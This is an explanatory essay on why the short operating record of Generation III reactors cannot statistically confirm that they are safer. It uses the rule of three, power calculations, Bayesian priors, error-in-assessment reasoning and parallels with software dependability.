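The main Generation III and III+ designs will have operated for about 230 reactor-years without a core melt by the end of 2026. By the rule of three, this excludes only core-melt rates above 1 in 77 reactor-years. A broader definition would include more reactors. Wagner (2026), in *Experience to date with Generation III reactors in Czechia*, puts Generation III at more than 10% of the world fleet. Even 500 reactor-years, a generous upper limit, would exclude only rates above 1 in 167.

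An analyst can also ask how strongly the record favours one hypothesis over another. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the newer designs are no better than the historical rate of 1 in 3,700, the probability of a clean record is

e^(−230/3,700) ≈ 0.94

If the newer reactors can never melt down, the probability of a clean record is 1, compared with 0.94 at the old meltdown rate. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.94, or about 1.06, which is the maximum for any hypothesis that the newer reactors are safer. With 500 reactor-years, the old rate would produce a clean record 87% of the time, and the ratio would be at most about 1.15.

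Suppose someone initially thinks the new designs are equally likely to be perfectly safe or no better than the old ones. After 230 clean reactor-years, that person should raise their estimate of the chance of perfect safety from 50% to 51.5%, and after 500, to about 53%.

Better evidence will take decades. According to the IAEA, 72 reactors joined the grid in the decade to 2024, or about seven a year. If that pace continues, all new reactors use newer designs, and none of them close, the newer fleet will pass 11,100 reactor-years of operation in the late 2070s. An accident-free record until then would show only that these reactors have fewer than one accident per 3,700 reactor-years.

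### Detecting a tenfold improvement

The rule of three assumes a record with no core melts, but a reactor can be much safer than its predecessors and still have one. A fairer test would allow for that. The test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real improvement, and researchers commonly aim for at least 80%.

Suppose that older reactors have one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years and a new design has one per 37,000. If the new design passes only if it has no melts, the test needs 11,100 reactor-years. At the new design's rate, there is a 26% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the test's power is 74%. A longer test would have less power because there would be more time for a melt.

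The analyst can instead let the design pass with one melt. To keep the chance of wrongly passing an unimproved design at 5%, the test must last long enough for the old rate to produce 4.74 melts on average:

T = 4.74 × 3,700 ≈ 17,600 reactor-years

At the new rate, the expected number of melts in that period is 0.474. The chance of one or none is

e^(−0.474) × (1 + 0.474) ≈ 0.92

The test then has a statistical power of 92%, above the usual target of 80%. No shorter test of this kind reaches 80%, because the number of core melts it allows must be a whole number.

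| True improvement | Melts allowed | Reactor-years needed | Years for 440 reactors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 71,900 | 163 | 82% |
| 10-fold | 1 | 17,600 | 40 | 92% |
| 100-fold | 0 | 11,100 | 25 | 97% |

The 38 newer reactors already counted would have to run for more than 450 years to test for a tenfold improvement on their own. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. If experience only halved the melt rate, the world's reactors would have to run for more than 150 years to confirm it.

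These figures also treat the old rate as known exactly, although it comes from only four melts in 14,766 reactor-years. The exact binomial test, used above to compare melts before and after Chernobyl, allows for chance in both records. With that test, an 82% chance of detecting a tenfold improvement requires about 28,300 reactor-years, or 64 years of operation for 440 reactors.

The safer older reactors are, the longer it takes to confirm that newer ones are safer still. If today's older reactors have already improved to 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years, detecting a further tenfold improvement would take about 47,000 reactor-years, even if the older rate were known exactly.

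### An improvement nobody has shown

The core-melt record of the newest designs has not shown that they are safer, but this does not mean there has been no improvement. Their 230 reactor-years of operation are too few to show one, however safe the designs are, because even a record with no core melts would have a 94% chance of occurring if they were no safer than earlier designs.

Showing that there had been no worthwhile improvement would require evidence that made a large improvement implausible. One early melt would provide some of that evidence. The chance of at least one melt in 230 reactor-years is about 0.6% at the new rate of 1 in 37,000 reactor-years, compared with 6% at the old rate of 1 in 3,700. A melt would therefore favour the old rate by about ten to one, whereas a clean record favours the new rate by only 1.06 to one.

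The same caution applies to statistical tests on the older fleet. The lack of detectable learning in the *Guardian*'s short list of events does not prove that the industry learned nothing, just as India's record does not prove safety.

### The case for engineering knowledge

Engineers can reasonably object that they can learn about a reactor's safety without waiting for it to fail. They know that gravity moves water without electricity. They can test valves thousands of times, measure the strength of steel and check a cooling system at full scale. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque think it odd to predict accidents from a few historical observations alone, when engineers have spent 40 years studying their possible causes.

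A Bayesian analysis can combine that knowledge with the operating record. Its starting spread of rates, called the prior, can reflect what engineers know instead of treating all rates as equally likely. For a Poisson process, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The analyst's knowledge counts as if it were a record of a melts in b reactor-years. After observing n melts in T reactor-years, the expected rate is

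(a + n) / (b + T)

The ratio a/b is the analyst's best guess at the rate, and a larger b means more confidence in that guess. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque took one prior, of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, from the NRC's 1990 assessments. They also tried a weaker prior, with a = 1 and b = 3,500, based on the upper bound in the 1975 study. The weaker prior gave an estimate for 2011 of about one melt in 1,700 reactor-years, close to the result from the accident record alone.

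Those priors were small compared with the roughly 14,500 reactor-years in the record, but for a new design the prior is large compared with the record. An analyst who converts the EPR's calculated rate in the same way gets a = 1 and b = 1.4 million, which far outweighs any operating record the reactors could build up in a human lifetime. The table applies this prior and three others to an imagined design with 230 reactor-years of experience.

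| Prior | Expected rate beforehand | After 230 years with no melt | After 230 years with one melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 melt in 3,500 reactor-years | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 3,730 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 melt in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,230 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 1 melt in 1.4 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 700,000 |
| 0.01 melts in 14,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 1.42 million | 1 in 14,000 |

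As long as there are no core melts, each analyst's estimate stays almost the same as their prior estimate. The design looks 400 times safer with the third prior than with the first, and that difference comes entirely from the assessment.

The third analyst's confidence is also hard to defend. This analyst would have put the chance of a melt in the first 230 reactor-years at about 1 in 6,000, yet after seeing one would still expect only one melt in 700,000 reactor-years. The fourth analyst starts with the same best guess but a hundredth of the confidence, and would raise the estimated rate a hundredfold after the same melt. A record without melts cannot show which analyst's initial level of confidence was right.

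Good engineering evidence can justify a strong prior and should outweigh a short operating record. But with a strong prior, the case for the new design depends on the quality of that evidence, and more years of clean operation strengthen the case very little.

### When the assessment may be wrong

A risk assessment gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the assessment is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when the reported probability is very small, because the chance of a serious mistake in the argument may be much larger. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

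P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report usually gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. If that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

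The same formula works for a reactor. Suppose the EPR would be no safer than the historical average of 1 in 3,700 if its safety assessment were badly wrong.

| Chance that the assessment is badly wrong | Overall core melt rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 290,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 36,000 |

Once the chance of a bad error passes about 0.26%, errors contribute more to the estimate than all the accident sequences in the model. But even at 10%, the reactor would be about ten times safer than the historical average.

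Ord and colleagues had no direct figures for errors in risk assessments, so they looked at error rates in other careful work. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The chance of error also grows with the length of an argument. If each of 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%.

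"Probing the Improbable" divides errors into three kinds: a wrong theory, an inadequate model and a mistaken calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the theory right but left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. For reactors, the model is the weakest part. Nobody seriously doubts the physics of decay heat, but analysts can overlook a shared fuel supply. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the significant American accident precursors between 2000 and 2010.

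Raju gives an example from aviation. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries of its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 flight hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

One objection is that an error could just as well make a reactor look too dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but reply that when the reported figure is close to zero, nearly all the alternatives are higher. That reply is weaker for reactors, because analysts often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. A new reactor also still has its passive cooling even if its assessment is flawed, so its true rate need not be as high as an old reactor's. If a bad error meant a rate of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 3,700, a 1% chance of such an error would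 raise the EPR's estimate only from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 1.1 million. The formula shows why the reported figure is too low to take literally, but the size of the correction depends on guesses about how likely a bad error is and what the rate would be if there were one.

Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments can reduce the chance of error to an acceptable level. They recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations, that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger, and that analysts check a model's predictions against smaller, more common events. For reactors, analysts can use near misses for this last check.

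Operating experience can also help expose a bad assessment, though mostly through failures. Suppose an analyst begins with a 10% chance that the EPR's assessment is badly wrong in the first sense, with a true rate of one melt per 3,700 reactor-years. After 230 reactor-years without a melt, that chance falls only to 9.5%. One melt in the same period would raise it to about 98%.

### The same problem in software

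Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion about programs that control aircraft and other dangerous machinery. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it a 50% chance of running for at least as long again before it fails. To give it the same chance of running for another billion hours, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without a failure.

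They then tried to use prior belief to make up for the missing test time. Suppose a program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Using a gamma prior, they found that an observer could conclude the program met the requirement only by starting with nearly a 50% belief that it would last a million hours, so the test added almost nothing to that belief.

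A developer's good reputation is weaker evidence that a new design is safe than it might seem. If all n designs produced by a method have succeeded, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or seven in eight after six successes. The newer reactors include about six main designs, but no one yet knows whether any of them meets its calculated accident rate.

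Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers have better grounds for confidence in simple physical equipment than in software. Engineers can make a pipe stronger than it needs to be, but they can't add a similar margin to a program. Complex hardware can also have design faults, though, and for these the difference is smaller. It is easier to show that a reactor can withstand a known load than to rule out an unforeseen combination of failures.

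Modern reactors also depend directly on software. British guidelines of the early 1990s barred analysts from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of the proposed British EPR had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B, an older British reactor. Demonstrating the EPR figure directly would take three billion tests. Faster computers can simulate far more tests, but the simulation may be unrealistic or fail to detect wrong answers.

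Using several independent systems is a partial solution. In experiments, programs written separately by different teams were more reliable together than alone, but much less reliable than they would have been if their failures had been independent. Some problems are hard for everyone, so different teams make mistakes in the same places. Separate teams of risk analysts could do the same, which would limit how much a second assessment can reduce the chance of error.

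### Reactors change during the test

All the calculations so far assume that the reactors stay the same throughout the test. The reactors that closed in 2025 had an average age of 48.7 years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). A 680-year test would therefore last about 14 reactor lifetimes. No one would still be building the original design by the end, and the test results would come centuries too late for anyone deciding whether to build it.

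Longer reactor lifetimes would not provide enough operating experience. Wagner gives a design life of 60 to 80 years for Generation III. Even if each reactor ran for 80 years, confirming a rate of 1 core melt in 100,000 reactor-years would take 3,750 reactors of one design, with no melts. Ruling out the historical rate of 1 in 3,700 would take about 140. Four EPRs were in service worldwide at the end of 2025.

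Pooling several designs would build up operating experience faster, but the analyst must then assume the designs are alike in the ways that matter. Operators also change each plant as they run it, by replacing equipment, rewriting procedures and fixing faults. Strictly, each important change creates a slightly different reactor with no operating record of its own. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it has not is to run the system for a long time afterwards.

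Developing reactors gradually, as is done with airliners, could get around this, but a few hundred reactors cannot build up a convincing record between generations. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that strengthening one part of a complicated system can shift the strain to another part.

### Plants that fail for the same reason

The rule of three also assumes that each reactor-year is an independent trial. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque question this, because most reactors running in one year are still running the next, with the same strengths and weaknesses. A hidden design flaw, for example, persists across reactor-years.

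Reactors at the same site also share its hazards. Suppose every site has four reactors, and the main danger is a flood that would melt all four cores. Then 300,000 reactor-years are only 75,000 site-years of exposure. A record with no meltdowns would rule out destructive floods more frequent than once in 25,000 years at each site, instead of once in 100,000. Since each flood would melt four cores, the average could still be one melt per 25,000 reactor-years, four times the target.

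The operating record of a new design also lacks evidence about ageing. The first AP1000 joined the grid in 2018, so no reactor of that design is more than about eight years old. The fleet's 42 reactor-years provide no information about a weakness that appears after 40 years of heat and radiation. Building a thousand more would add 8,000 reactor-years in their first eight years, but none from an old AP1000. If the design had such a weakness, all of those reactors would reach the dangerous age within a few years of one another.
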